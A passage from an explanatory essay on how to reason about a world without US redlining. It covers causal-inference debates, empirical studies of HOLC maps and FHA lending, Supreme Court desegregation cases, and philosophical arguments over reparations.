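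Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that his interventions are operations on equations and need not be possible in practice. No law or educational campaign can end smoking, but scientists may still ask how smoking affects cancer, and they can often work out the answer from experiments that are possible, such as a ban on cigarette advertising. Suppose a ban reduces the share of smokers by 10 percentage points and prevents one death from lung cancer per 1,000 people. If advertising affects lung cancer only through smoking, and the effect is proportional to the drop in smoking, then ending smoking in a town where 30 percent of people smoke would prevent three deaths per 1,000.

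Pearl also thinks that predictions about messy policies depend on these ideal quantities. Researchers can often break a policy that does several things at once into simple changes, then combine their effects. For example, a fair lending law might increase loans to Black families and raise lenders' costs. An economist who knew the effect of each change could estimate the law's overall effect.

Cartwright and Pearl also disagree about mechanisms that share a common basis. Cartwright compares many economic systems to a carburettor, in which the shape of one chamber determines several flows of fuel and air, so an engineer who reshapes it to change one flow will change the others. Pearl answers that the engineer could fit a regulator to one tube and leave the chamber alone. In housing, the belief that Black neighbours lowered house values supported both the FHA's rule and many covenants. Removing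 that belief would have weakened the support for both, but a president could have ordered the FHA to ignore race without changing what developers believed.

Pearl makes the stronger case that such questions make sense, because a change can be well-defined even if every real way of making it has side effects. But Cartwright is right that a government can't predict what its policy will do from this alone, and inferring an ideal quantity from a possible experiment can require strong assumptions. The smoking calculation, for example, fails if advertising affects cancer other than through smoking. For redlining, the available "experiments" are mostly reforms from the 1960s, which came too late to be a good guide to what a neutral FHA would have done in 1935.

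Cartwright still sees a use for the ideal quantities. They can measure how much one factor contributes to another, and she accepts that we need to know such contributions to build the causal models we use to answer practical questions.

### Explaining the past and planning a reform

Vandenbroucke and colleagues endorse a distinction between two notions of cause, one for designing a policy and another for finding out where a problem came from. Dong similarly argues that obesity may explain deaths better than particular habits do, even if governments can act more easily on the habits. Daniel and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where researchers estimated how many patients would have died if none had caught an infection in hospital. That estimate shows how harmful the infections are, but any real programme to prevent them would probably have other effects too, so its effect on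 deaths could be different.

A historian who wants to know how much the FHA's rule contributed to racial inequality can use an ideal intervention. They might specify that, from January 1935, underwriters ignore the race of applicants and neighbours, apply the same down payments and loan terms to everyone, and keep their other standards. Builders, suburbs and private lenders are free to respond. The historian does not have to explain who gave the order or whether Congress would have allowed it.

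An official planning Kennedy's 1962 order needed a different description of the removal. The official would have had to ask whether underwriters would comply, who would check, and whether lenders would avoid the order through loans without government insurance, which the order did not cover. The starting point was also different, since by 1962 many suburbs were already white and many Black families had missed decades of rising house prices.

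The two questions can therefore have very different answers. Suppose the historian's intervention would have left the typical Black family $40,000 richer, while the 1962 order made it only $5,000 richer. The $5,000 figure would not show that redlining had done little harm, because the order came late and covered few loans. The $40,000 figure would not show that ending redlining in 1962 could have repaired the damage. A reformer who wanted to repair it might have done more by giving families money for a down payment, even though the FHA's wrong was not a failure to make such grants.

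Some historical questions need the planner's kind of detail. A historian who blames the FHA's director for failing to drop the rule needs to know what the director could have ordered in 1935, whether the staff would have obeyed, and how lenders would have reacted. An ideal intervention can show how much harm the rule did, but the director could have prevented only the harm that a real order would have stopped.

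## What have studies found about redlining, and what did they hold fixed?

To measure the harm done by the FHA's racial rule, a historian would ideally change what underwriters did from January 1935 and leave everyone else free to respond. Most economists who study redlining have instead estimated the effects of the coloured maps drawn by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). They have a practical reason, since many of those maps survive and the FHA destroyed nearly all of its own.

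### Neighbours on either side of a line

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, compared people who lived within a quarter mile of a boundary between two grades. They used maps of 149 cities and census data from 1910 to 2010.

Surveyors tended to draw lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so simply comparing the two sides would be misleading. At boundaries between red (D) and yellow (C) areas, the Black share of residents was already about 3 percentage points higher on the red side in 1910 and 6 points higher in 1930.

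Aaronson and colleagues therefore needed to know how such gaps would have developed if no line had been drawn. They laid a grid of half-mile squares over each city and chose grid lines that ran through areas of a single grade. Some of these imaginary boundaries happened to separate blocks that differed, and the researchers gave most weight to those whose two sides had been diverging before 1930 in the same way as the two sides of a real boundary.

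| Gap in the Black share of residents (percentage points) | 1930 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real boundaries | 6.2 | 11.3 | +5.1 |
| Imaginary boundaries | 5.3 | −0.7 | −6.0 |

The estimated effect in 1970 is the difference between the two changes, 11.1 points. By 2010 it had shrunk to about 2 points.

More than half of the 11.1 points comes from gaps closing at the imaginary boundaries rather than widening at the real ones. An imaginary boundary inside a red area has redlined blocks on both sides, so the gap there may have closed because lenders treated the whole area equally badly. The comparison shows what happened when two neighbouring places had the same grade, not what would have happened if nobody had graded them.

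As a check, the researchers looked only at the real boundaries that were least likely to exist according to their statistical model. A surveyor might have drawn one of these along a convenient street just to close off an area. The gap at these boundaries was less than 1 point before the maps were drawn, rose to 9.1 points in 1970 and fell to 1.6 by 2010. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so their similar results are reassuring.

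Housing followed the same pattern. The home ownership gap at red-yellow boundaries stayed at 3 to 4 percentage points until 1980, while the gap at the imaginary boundaries closed. The house value gap grew from roughly 16 percent in 1930 to 27 percent in 1980, then fell below 3 percent by 2010.

Yellow areas also suffered where they bordered blue (B) ones. Hardly any Black people lived on either side of these boundaries in 1930, but by 1970 the Black share of the population was over 8 percentage points higher on the yellow side. The home ownership gap was still 7 points in 2010, but was only half as large at the boundaries that were least likely to have been drawn.

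Aaronson and colleagues calculate that the maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the differences in racial makeup and home ownership between whole red and yellow neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the difference in house values. Even by their estimates, most of the differences in racial makeup and home ownership had other causes.

### Did the maps do the excluding?

Fishback and colleagues doubt that the maps had much influence on lenders, since the FHA was avoiding the same areas before the maps existed. The FHA also had better information. In January 1935 it published a study that used data on all 1,167 blocks in Peoria to test whether block data could help it rate neighbourhoods for risk. By the end of that year, federal relief agencies had collected such data for 152 cities.

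The HOLC tried to keep its maps confidential, and historians disagree about whether it succeeded. A Chicago real-estate official wrote to the director of the mapping programme, hoping to "borrow" a map "when you are not looking". Aaronson and colleagues cite the letter as a sign that some lenders saw the maps, but Fishback and colleagues point out that it could also be evidence that the agency refused to share them.

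If lenders never used the maps, something else must explain why neighbourhoods diverged along the maps' lines. Fishback and colleagues suggest that the attitudes behind the maps lasted. Research summarised in NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) found that Black households in Northern cities were concentrated in distressed areas years before the maps. The working paper by Fishback and colleagues concluded that the maps had little effect on where lenders made loans. The final version is slightly more cautious and describes the ways the maps could have affected this as "likely quite limited".

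Aaronson and colleagues' estimates do not depend on lenders having consulted the HOLC's own maps. On a surviving FHA map of Chicago, areas with about 82 percent of the city's population have the same grade as on the HOLC map. The researchers say their estimates combine the effects of both agencies where the boundaries on their maps coincide.

The FHA would have refused to insure most loans on the red side even without the maps, so much of the 11-point gap might have opened anyway. If so, the estimate overstates what abolishing the maps could have achieved. It might be better evidence of the effect of the FHA's rule, but only of the part that differed from one side of a street to the other.

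### Both sides belong to the same city

A boundary comparison measures the gap between two sides of a line, and many histories can produce the same gap. In the table, which uses invented numbers, houses on both sides would be worth 100 without the line.

| What the line causes | Lower-graded side | Higher-graded side | Gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders leave the lower-graded side | 90 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
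| Lenders move their money across the line | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0 |
| Decline spreads to both sides | 80 | 90 | 10 | 15 |

A researcher who sees only the gap of 10 cannot tell whether the city lost nothing or a great deal. The problem gets worse closer to the line, where the two sides are most alike but also affect each other most.

Comparing neighbourhoods on either side of a boundary cannot detect harm that affected both sides equally. If private lenders rejected Black applicants throughout a city, their discrimination would create no gap at the boundary. Boundary studies therefore estimate the effect of a neighbourhood's grade, given that its city and country practised redlining, but cannot estimate the effect of redlining itself.

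They also include what later institutions did with the places that had declined. Aaronson and colleagues think that neighbourhoods with low grades may have lost political influence, making it easier for governments to put public housing and highways there. In *Building Segregation*, Bressler (2025) used records of over a million public housing units built between 1935 and 1973, and found that construction caused large and lasting increases in a neighbourhood's Black population share and reduced its median income. If low grades attracted public housing, these changes are part of the effect of a low grade. But the same map might have had a smaller effect in a country that had built its public housing differently.

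### Cities with and without maps

The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities that had 40,000 to 50,000 people in 1930 with 26 unmapped cities that had 30,000 to 40,000. From 1930 to 1980, home ownership rose from 48 to 55 percent in the mapped cities and from 46 to 58 percent in the unmapped ones, a gain 5 points larger. House values and rents also grew more slowly in the mapped cities, and the Black share of the population grew faster. The researchers found no similar pattern when they repeated the comparison at a population of 25,000, where no such cutoff applied.

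This is the strongest evidence that the maps themselves mattered. Surveyors' skill at predicting which streets would decline cannot explain the result, and money that only moved across a line within a city would not change the city's average. But the evidence covers only 53 small cities, and almost 90 percent of the census tracts in the smaller mapped cities had one of the two lowest grades, so the result may not apply to Chicago or Baltimore.

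In *We Built This*, Faber (2020) compared a wider range of cities and also found that those the HOLC appraised became more segregated than those it did not. The gap appeared between 1930 and 1950 and remained in 2010. Because the HOLC chose larger cities, this comparison depends more on adjusting for other differences between large and small cities.

In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) trained a computer program to imitate the HOLC's surveyors so that they could compare neighbourhoods as well as cities. The program matched the surveyors' grades for more than 90 percent of the mapped neighbourhoods held out for testing. They used it to draw the maps that smaller cities would have received. By 1940, property values in red areas had fallen substantially compared with those in the neighbourhoods the program graded red in the smaller cities, and the Black share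 of residents had risen moderately. The effect on property values lasted until the early 1980s and was concentrated in historically Black neighbourhoods. White residents, but not Black residents, became more likely to leave red areas.

The FHA operated on both sides of the 40,000 threshold, and Hynsjö and Perdoni know of no evidence that it behaved differently on either side. Their comparison therefore removes the maps but holds fixed the FHA's rule, private discrimination and covenants. They say they haven't measured the effect of racial discrimination in lending. That would require "control cities with color-blind mortgage lending", which did not exist.

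These results may be compatible with those of Fishback and colleagues. The FHA had its own block data mainly for larger cities, and for few of the small cities near the threshold. Perhaps the maps gave officials or lenders new information in small cities but very little in Baltimore. Nobody has shown this, and the maps would have been useful to the FHA for only a few years, because by 1942 it had block data for 345 urban areas.

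### Who received the federal loans

More direct evidence about the FHA came out in July 2026. *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US* (Hamm 2026) describes a study in *Nature* by Katherine Thomas, Wenfei Xu, Thomas Storrs and Jacob Faber. They digitised over 100,000 paper records of federally backed mortgages in 38 states and matched them to the census. Between 1935 and 1947, Black borrowers received 2 percent of FHA loans and 5 percent of those backed by the Veterans Administration (VA), which helped returning soldiers buy homes. Black Americans were about 10 percent of both the population and veterans.

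The records come from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation Mortgage Company, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Research Finds Historical Racial Inequities in Federal Mortgage Lending* (2026). Loans that passed through one company may not have been typical, but the sample is much larger than that of Fishback and colleagues and covers far more of the country.

A neutral FHA would probably have fallen short of the 10 percent figure, which is a standard of fair shares. To reach it, the agency would have had to make five times as many loans to Black families as it did, which assumes that they would have applied and qualified at the same rate as everyone else. But the typical FHA borrower in the three cities that Fishback and colleagues studied had an income around the 75th percentile, and far fewer Black families earned that much.

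The VA, another federal mortgage programme working in the same segregated country, gave Black borrowers more than twice the share that the FHA did. This suggests that the FHA could have lent to more Black borrowers even without a general decline in racism, although veterans differ from other borrowers and the VA excluded many Black families too.

The FHA's 1934 manual warned against undesirable "racial or nationality groups", but immigrants received 10 percent of FHA loans while making up just over 9 percent of the population. Underwriters seem to have enforced the warning about race much more strictly than the one about nationality, so we can't reliably infer what they would have done just by imagining the manual without those words.

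Equal treatment by the FHA would have had a small direct effect at first. Fishback and colleagues estimate that by 1940 the FHA had reached about 2 percent of Black homeowners in Baltimore and 8 percent of white ones. At the white rate, Black borrowers there would have received roughly 100 loans instead of 25. But by the 1950s, the FHA and the VA together insured about half of all outstanding mortgages on houses and small residential buildings, and exclusion from them did far more harm.

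### Discrimination that a lender inherits

Raw shares like these do not show how much of a gap comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently. In *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas separate this from discrimination that works through the applications themselves. They define three quantities:

1. Total discrimination is the gap in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups.
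2. Direct discrimination is the gap between people whose applications are identical except for their group.
3. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the total. It arises because equally qualified people from different groups have different applications.

Suppose that, among families who would repay a mortgage, 80 percent of white families and 40 percent of Black families live in areas with stable house prices. A lender that never looks at race approves 90 percent of applications from those areas and 50 percent from other areas. It therefore approves 82 percent of the white families and 66 percent of the Black families. Direct discrimination is zero and systemic discrimination is 16 percentage points. If the lender also approved Black families at a rate 5 percentage points lower in each kind of area (85 percent instead of 90, and 45 instead of 50), total discrimination would be 21 points,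 of which 5 would be direct.

Experiments that send out identical applications under different names can detect only the 5 points, because they hold everything else in the application fixed. If redlining is the reason so few Black families live in areas with stable prices, these experiments cannot detect its lasting effects.

The result also depends on how researchers define "qualified." Exclusion from home ownership can make a family poorer and so less able to repay a later loan. Comparing families with the same ability to repay in 1960 leaves out that harm, while comparing families with the same income in 1930 includes it, along with the effects of everything else that happened to them in between. Even a perfect measure of systemic discrimination would not show how much of it redlining caused, since covenants and wage discrimination also shape what goes into a loan application.

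### Letting a whole city adjust

Some economists build models in which people move and prices and neighbourhoods change in response to a policy. *Unequal Access* (Weiwu 2024) uses such a model to study how interstate highways affected 25 American cities in the 1960s. The highways harmed people who lived next to them and shortened journeys mainly for people in the suburbs. In the model, they reduced Black households' welfare by about 1 percent and raised white households' welfare by 2.9 percent.

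Weiwu uses the HOLC's lines as a proxy for all the barriers that kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods. The Black population was about four times as large just inside a redlined area as just outside it. House prices, preferences about neighbours' race and social class explain roughly a third of this difference, and Weiwu attributes the other 65 percent to the barriers.

Removing the barriers only at the redlining boundaries barely narrowed the racial gap in the effects of highways. When Weiwu removed them everywhere, so that Black families had the same access to every neighbourhood as white families, the gap shrank by 54 percent. Black households then gained about 1 percent from the highways, and white households gained as much as before. The difference shows that little of the city's segregation lay along the redlining boundaries. Suburbs far from any red area excluded Black families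 more completely than the blocks next to one did.

House prices, wages and the racial mix of neighbourhoods all adjust in this model, but preferences about neighbours' race stay as they were in the 1960s. If the FHA's warnings strengthened those preferences, a city that never had the barriers would have differed more from the real one than the model implies. "Barriers" also covers anything the other variables don't explain, which is one reason Weiwu describes equal access everywhere as an upper bound. The 54 percent refers to the unequal effects of highways. Weiwu did not set out to calculate how much wealth the barriers cost Black families.

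Gregory, Kozlowski and Rubinton (2024) modelled St. Louis around 2000 in *The Impact of Racial Segregation on College Attainment in Spatial Equilibrium*. Race affects families in three ways in their model: Black workers earn less, people care about their neighbours' race, and Black families face extra costs when they move. Together these produce 71 percent of the city's measured segregation and 64 percent of the 28-point gap in college attainment between Black and white children. They then removed each one while keeping the other two.

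- With equal wages, Black children became better educated, but segregation did not fall much. *Residential Segregation in General Equilibrium*, a study of the San Francisco Bay Area, similarly found that equalising income and education would be unlikely to reduce segregation significantly.
- Without preferences about neighbours' race, segregation fell sharply and the college gap narrowed.
- With equal moving costs, neither changed much.

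The last result concerns removing barriers from a city that had already been segregated for generations, so it doesn't show that barriers like redlining never mattered much. With the same wages, preferences and moving costs, the model has a second equilibrium in which St. Louis is more integrated and the college gap is smaller. Gregory and colleagues think a history of legal segregation, including covenants and redlining, probably put the real city in the segregated equilibrium, and they show that it can stay there after the legal barriers are gone.

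As in Schelling's neighbourhood, St. Louis might therefore have ended up integrated if it had never had redlining, even though abolishing redlining late did not integrate it. But Gregory and colleagues did not simulate the city's history from the 1930s without the barriers, so they cannot say which equilibrium it would have reached.

### The wealth gap since Emancipation

In 1860, when 90 percent of Black Americans were enslaved, white Americans had almost 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans. By 1870 the ratio was below 30 to 1, according to NBER's *Exploring 160 Years of the Black-White Wealth Gap*. Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wealth of Two Nations*, put it at 6 to 1 in recent years. They also concluded that the two groups would still be far from equal wealth today even if both had been able to accumulate wealth under equal conditions since Emancipation.

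An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a white family starts with 60 units of wealth and a Black family with 1. In each generation, rising asset prices increase each family's existing wealth by half, and each family saves another 10 units.

| Generation | White family | Black family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 160 | 27.3 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 250 | 50.9 | 4.9 |
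| 5 | 588 | 139 | 4.2 |

The ratio falls quickly at first, because the Black family starts with so little that its savings make a large difference. The decline then slows, and if savings stay at 10, the ratio never drops below 3.8. The wealthier family gains more from rising asset prices because it owns more assets. If incomes grew fast enough for savings to outpace these gains, the ratio would eventually approach 1, but this could take a very long time.

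Derenoncourt and colleagues report that actual convergence was slower than the equal-conditions benchmark and stalled after 1950. Since the 1980s the gap has widened again, because capital gains have mostly gone to white households and incomes have stopped converging.

The benchmark assumes equal conditions, so it removes redlining, Jim Crow, wage discrimination and unequal schooling together, while keeping the two groups' unequal starting wealth. It can still set a rough limit on claims about redlining. If the gap would have remained wide without any of these injustices, redlining alone is unlikely to account for more than the difference between the actual gap and the benchmark. The stall after 1950 doesn't show how much of that difference is due to redlining, because many other things were expanding at the same time as the federal mortgage programmes.

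### Which worlds without redlining has anyone estimated?

These studies change very different things, and what they keep in place differs just as much.

| Study | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and colleagues, boundaries | A neighbourhood's grade relative to the one next to it | Redlining elsewhere in the city and the country |
| Hynsjö and Perdoni | Whether the HOLC mapped a city | The FHA's rule, private discrimination and covenants |
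| Weiwu | Barriers to living in white neighbourhoods in the 1960s | Preferences about neighbours' race |
| Gregory and colleagues | Wages, preferences or moving costs around 2000 | The other two, and a city that is already segregated |
| Derenoncourt and colleagues | All unequal conditions since Emancipation | The wealth each group had at the start |

The best-supported answer is to the narrow question of what would have happened if the HOLC had not mapped a smaller city. House values in the areas the HOLC rated worst would probably have been higher until about 1980, and a somewhat smaller share of the residents there would have been Black. Few people who ask about American cities without redlining have this question in mind.

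None of the studies in the table estimates what would have happened with no FHA, a neutral FHA, or one that dropped its racial rule in 1948. Researchers have good evidence, from Baltimore and now from 38 states, about the FHA's exclusion of Black families, but they know much less about what would have followed if a neutral FHA had insured those families' loans. Economists could use the new records to trace Black families who did get an insured mortgage and compare them with similar families who did not. That would show what one loan was worth to one family in a segregated country. To estimate what would have happened if Black families had routinely received such loans, economists would still have to estimate how white homeowners, builders and suburban governments would have responded.

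## How do courts and reparations arguments use the world without the injustice?

Judges, unlike historians, have to decide a question about redlining without waiting for better evidence. In the 1970s, American judges had to work out how much of the segregation in a city's schools came from the school board's illegal acts and how much had other causes, such as segregated housing.

### The first Dayton case

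In 1972 a group of parents sued the school board of Dayton, Ohio, for segregating its schools, although Ohio had forbidden separate schools for Black and white children since 1888. The trial judge ruled against the board because most of its schools were racially unbalanced, optional attendance zones had let some white pupils avoid mainly Black high schools, and a newly elected board had withdrawn resolutions in which the old one admitted a part in creating segregation. An appeals court twice rejected the judge's remedies as too weak. The judge then ordered the board to bring every school's racial mix within 15 percent of the district's, which would mean transporting about 15,000 pupils.

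In *Dayton Board of Education v. Brinkman* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set this order aside because it was out of proportion to the violations. Racial imbalance alone did not violate the Constitution, and the optional zones affected a few high schools at most. The trial judge first had to determine "how much incremental segregative effect these violations had" by comparing the racial makeup of the city's schools with what it would have been without the violations. The remedy should correct only that difference.

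Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 percent of a district's pupils are Black and one of its high schools is 90 percent Black. If the school would have been 75 percent Black without the optional zone, the zone raised that share by 15 percentage points. The remedy should bring the school down to 75 percent, not 45, because the board is not liable for the remaining 30-point difference.

Finding the 75 is hard. If white families moved into the zone because it let their children avoid a mainly Black school, the violation also changed who lived where, so the judge can't simply hold housing fixed. The Court admitted that this was "a difficult task" but did not explain how to do it.

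### Denver's burden of proof

Four years earlier, in *Keyes v. School District No. 1, Denver, Colo.* (1973), the Court had made desegregation suits much easier for parents. No law had ever segregated Denver's schools. But for almost ten years after 1960, the board had deliberately segregated the schools in Park Hill, partly through its choice of attendance zones and building sites. Over a third of the city's Black pupils attended those schools. When the parents asked for desegregation in the centre of the city too, the lower courts required them to prove separately that the board had deliberately segregated the schools there.

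The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that once parents have proved deliberate segregation in a meaningful part of a school system, judges should presume that the board is also responsible for segregation elsewhere in the system. The board can rebut this presumption by proving that its decisions about the other schools were not influenced by a wish to segregate, or that its past acts did not contribute to those schools' present condition.

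Part of the Court's reasoning was causal. Concentrating Black pupils in one school keeps nearby schools white, and families choose homes partly for the schools, so a decision about one school can change whole neighbourhoods. The plans to desegregate Park Hill would have altered attendance at at least 29 schools. The Court also thought that a board that had deliberately segregated one area had probably acted from the same motive in others. It quoted a standard work on evidence that calls the question of who should have to prove what "merely a question of policy and fairness".

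In *Keyes*, the Court treated the links between schools as a reason to hold the school board responsible for more of the district's segregation, whereas critics of counterfactuals about redlining treat the links between institutions as a reason to abandon the question.

### Columbus, and Dayton again

In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick*. Nearly a third of the 96,000 pupils in Columbus, Ohio, were Black, and half of the city's 172 schools were at least 90 percent Black or 90 percent white. The trial judge found that the board was deliberately running a group of Black schools in 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional, and that it continued to choose boundaries and building sites that kept Black and white pupils apart.

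The board replied that many of these schools stood in areas that had become mostly Black, so they would have been segregated anyway. The trial judge accepted that housing segregation had many other causes, including restrictive covenants, zoning and federal agencies that financed housing. But schools and housing had influenced each other for decades. "It is not now possible to isolate these factors," the judge wrote, adding that the law did not require it.

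The Supreme Court upheld a plan that reassigned 42,000 pupils across the city. It agreed that the board's evidence was too weak and thought the changes in the neighbourhoods tended to confirm that segregated schools had helped to segregate housing.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the Dayton case a second time, by five votes to four. The trial judge had tried to follow the 1977 instructions and dismissed the case because the parents could not show that discrimination from more than 20 years earlier still had any effect. For example, the board had created Dunbar High School for Black pupils from the whole city and kept it that way until 1962. The judge found that Dunbar would have been almost all Black by 1960 anyway, because the area's Black population was growing.

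The appeals court reversed the judge's decision, and the Supreme Court agreed. Because the board had run a segregated system in 1954, judges should presume that that system had caused at least part of the present segregation, and the board had not proved otherwise. The parents did not have to measure the effect of each act.

The 1977 test still applied when parents proved only isolated violations. In those cases, judges had to estimate what would have happened without the violations, whereas they could presume much of this when violations were widespread.

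### What the burden of proof settles

Suppose the evidence shows that a school board caused between 10 and 60 percent of a city's school segregation, and no expert can narrow the range. If the parents must prove how much the board caused, they can prove only 10 percent. If the board must prove how much it did not cause, it can prove only 40 percent and has to remedy the other 60. The evidence is the same in both trials, and we learn nothing new from either verdict about what the city would have been like without the board's actions.

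Justice Potter Stewart made this point in an opinion covering both 1979 cases, writing that who bears the burden "can easily determine who prevails in the litigation". He would have ruled for the parents in Columbus, where the trial judge had found overt discrimination continuing into the 1970s, but not in Dayton. Both school systems had grown and changed so much since 1954 that he thought it unrealistic to presume that old discrimination still had major effects.

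Justice William Rehnquist objected that boards could not realistically rebut the presumption. A board's obvious defence is that its schools reflect segregated neighbourhoods, but the Columbus judge had treated reliance on neighbourhood schools as evidence against the board. Records from 30 or 40 years earlier were also often missing. Rehnquist called the reasoning in the second Dayton case a "cascade of presumptions".

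If no board could rebut the presumption, it would amount to a duty to integrate every school, regardless of how much segregation the board had caused. But Stewart suggested a partial defence, which the Columbus board had failed to establish, that some schools on the far eastern and northern edges of the district were so distant from Black neighbourhoods that the board's acts might never have affected them.

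Courts also have a good reason to make the wrongdoer bear the uncertainty. If parents had to prove the exact effect of each act, a school board that segregated for longer and in more ways would be safer in court, because its influence would be harder to separate from everything else. Putting the burden on boards means that some will have to undo segregation they did not cause. Accepting that result is a judgement about which mistake is worse, so a historian can't cite the Columbus decision as evidence of what Columbus would have been like without the board's segregation.

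A court can use a burden-of-proof rule to reach a verdict even if the counterfactual has an unknown answer or no answer. But someone still has to say what "without the violations" means, or the school board won't know what it has to prove. In 1977 the phrase seemed to mean a Dayton where the board had not committed certain acts. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a board with a segregated system in 1954 had a duty to dismantle it, and that each failure to do so continued the violation. It also placed a "heavy burden" on the Dayton board to justify any later action that prolonged the old system's effects.

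The comparison is then with a city whose board had spent 25 years integrating its schools. A school like Dunbar might have been almost all Black under a board that merely ignored race, but a board trying to integrate could have redrawn its attendance zone. The Court made the question easier partly by choosing a different world for the comparison. Rehnquist complained that no school board member in 1954 could have known of a duty to integrate.

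The judges also had to predict the effects of their remedies. The Columbus board proposed a plan that left out 22 all-white schools, and the trial judge rejected it because white families could have moved to those schools to avoid integration. Stewart replied that making a plan more effective was not enough reason to include schools the violations had not affected. Justice Lewis Powell expected many parents to leave for suburbs or private schools if courts imposed city-wide plans. A presumption about who caused past segregation does not help judges make these predictions.

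A court could use a similar presumption about redlining. If a Black family proved that the FHA had applied its racial rule to their loan in 1940, the government would have to prove that it would have refused them anyway for some other reason. That could settle whether they would have received the loan without the rule, but not how much wealth they lost over the following decades.

### Restoring people to where they would have been

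The Dayton board's lawyer said at oral argument in the second case that the 1977 test had the same purpose as all remedies, to restore victims to "the position they would have occupied" without the discrimination. Arguments about reparations usually start from this compensation principle too. The philosopher Robert Nozick applied it to the history of property in 1974, proposing that people correct past injustices by estimating who would have owned what if those injustices had not happened.

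In the earlier invented example, a typical Black family has $60,000 and would have had $100,000 if the FHA had been neutral. The principle would give them $40,000. They would still be $50,000 behind a typical white family, because the world with a neutral FHA still contains covenants and other injustices. Course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019) raise this as an objection to Nozick: why imagine away only one historical injustice instead of all of them? The best answer depends on who is paying. It is reasonable to ask the FHA to compensate people for its own rule, but a just society would owe this family more than $40,000.

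The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known case against the principle in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which discusses land taken from Indigenous peoples. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson disagrees with Waldron's arguments but grants that they have become conventional wisdom (abstract reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"*, 2011).

Waldron points out that what people would have owned depends on what they would have chosen. A family with an insured mortgage in 1940 might have kept the house, sold it after ten years, or gambled it away. We could handle this uncertainty by averaging the outcomes. If 60 percent of such families would have kept a house now worth $100,000, 30 percent would have sold it and saved $40,000, and 10 percent would have nothing, the average loss is $72,000.

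But even if we knew what the family would have chosen, Waldron doubts that a choice nobody made has any authority over who owns what now. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of a singer. I might have paid you to sing me to sleep if I had known how soothing your voice was, but I never agreed to, so I owe you nothing. Similarly, even if the family would have sold their house to a neighbour, the neighbour has no claim to it today.

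This objection is strongest against attempts to redistribute property along an imaginary chain of sales. It is weaker against compensation for a loss, because the average of $72,000 only estimates the family's loss and doesn't treat them as having sold anything. Still, it seems wrong for a thief to keep stolen money on the grounds that the victim would have gambled it away. A court could avoid that result by awarding the value at the time of the wrong plus interest, whatever the victim would have done next. The victim would then receive a definite sum, though it might differ from what they would have had without the wrong.

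Waldron also argues that changing circumstances can end an injustice. Suppose a group with plenty of water forces its way into using another group's waterhole. If a drought later dries up every other waterhole, justice may require the owners to share, and the intruders are then entitled to stay. This argument does not depend on what would have happened without the injustice. But it concerns who may use the waterhole now, and leaves open whether the owners deserve compensation for the years before the drought.

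Waldron accepts symbolic payments, which don't require knowing what would have happened without the injustice either. They can acknowledge a wrong without measuring the harm. In 1988, for example, the United States decided to pay $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War, whatever each had lost.

### Claimants who would never have been born

Another difficulty is that many claimants exist only because of the history they complain about. If the FHA had insured a couple's loan in 1940, they would have moved, their daily lives would have been different, and they would almost certainly have conceived their children at different times, from different eggs and sperm. Their daughter born in 1945 can't ask for the position she would have had without redlining, because she would not have existed.

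Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is worse for slavery than for redlining, because many people who were already alive when the FHA refused to insure mortgages in their neighbourhoods could make their own claims. But the problem still applies to most of their grandchildren.

One response is to treat a group as the claimant, since a tribe or nation can outlast its members. This works best for a group that held land in common and would still have existed without the injustice. It is harder to apply to Black Americans as a group if, as some theories hold, American institutions helped create the category.

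The philosopher Bernard Boxill defends reparations for slavery by focusing on the work that enslaved people did without pay. Their descendants can inherit a claim to their ancestors' unpaid wages, just as other people inherit debts owed to their parents. The heirs are people who exist, so it doesn't matter who would have been born without slavery. We also don't have to imagine the United States without slavery to know that enslaved people weren't paid, though we do have to decide what a fair wage would have been.

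Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) objects that Boxill leaves out another injustice, the capture and transportation of people from Africa. Restoring the world to how it would have been without that crime would seem to require deporting their descendants, which would be monstrous. The notes record a suggestion to apply the counterfactual test only when the victims would choose it. That is a sensible limit on remedies, but it doesn't determine how much compensation those who choose it should receive.

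Appealing to inherited claims also helps less with redlining. An unpaid worker has a claim to wages for work already done, but a family denied an insured loan lost an opportunity. To value that opportunity, we still have to ask what the family could have done with the loan.

### Why claims might fade

In 1981 the philosopher George Sher offered an explanation of why very old wrongs seem to call for less compensation. If a law school unfairly rejects an applicant who would have become a rich lawyer, it owes the applicant something, but not a lawyer's lifetime earnings, because earning them would have taken years of study and work that the applicant never did. The claim also shrinks if the applicant later passes up good chances to make up the loss.

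On this view, a family denied a mortgage could claim much of the rise in value of the house they would have bought, because that gain would have taken little effort on their part. They would have a weaker claim to the profits of a business they might have started by borrowing against the house. Over several generations, a growing share of what descendants would have had depends on work that nobody did, so the claim weakens.

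Sher's approach answers part of Waldron's objection by giving imaginary choices less weight the more the benefits depended on them. But it still relies on the counterfactual, because we have to know roughly what the family would have had, and how they would have got it, before we can decide how much to discount.

### A new wrong in each generation

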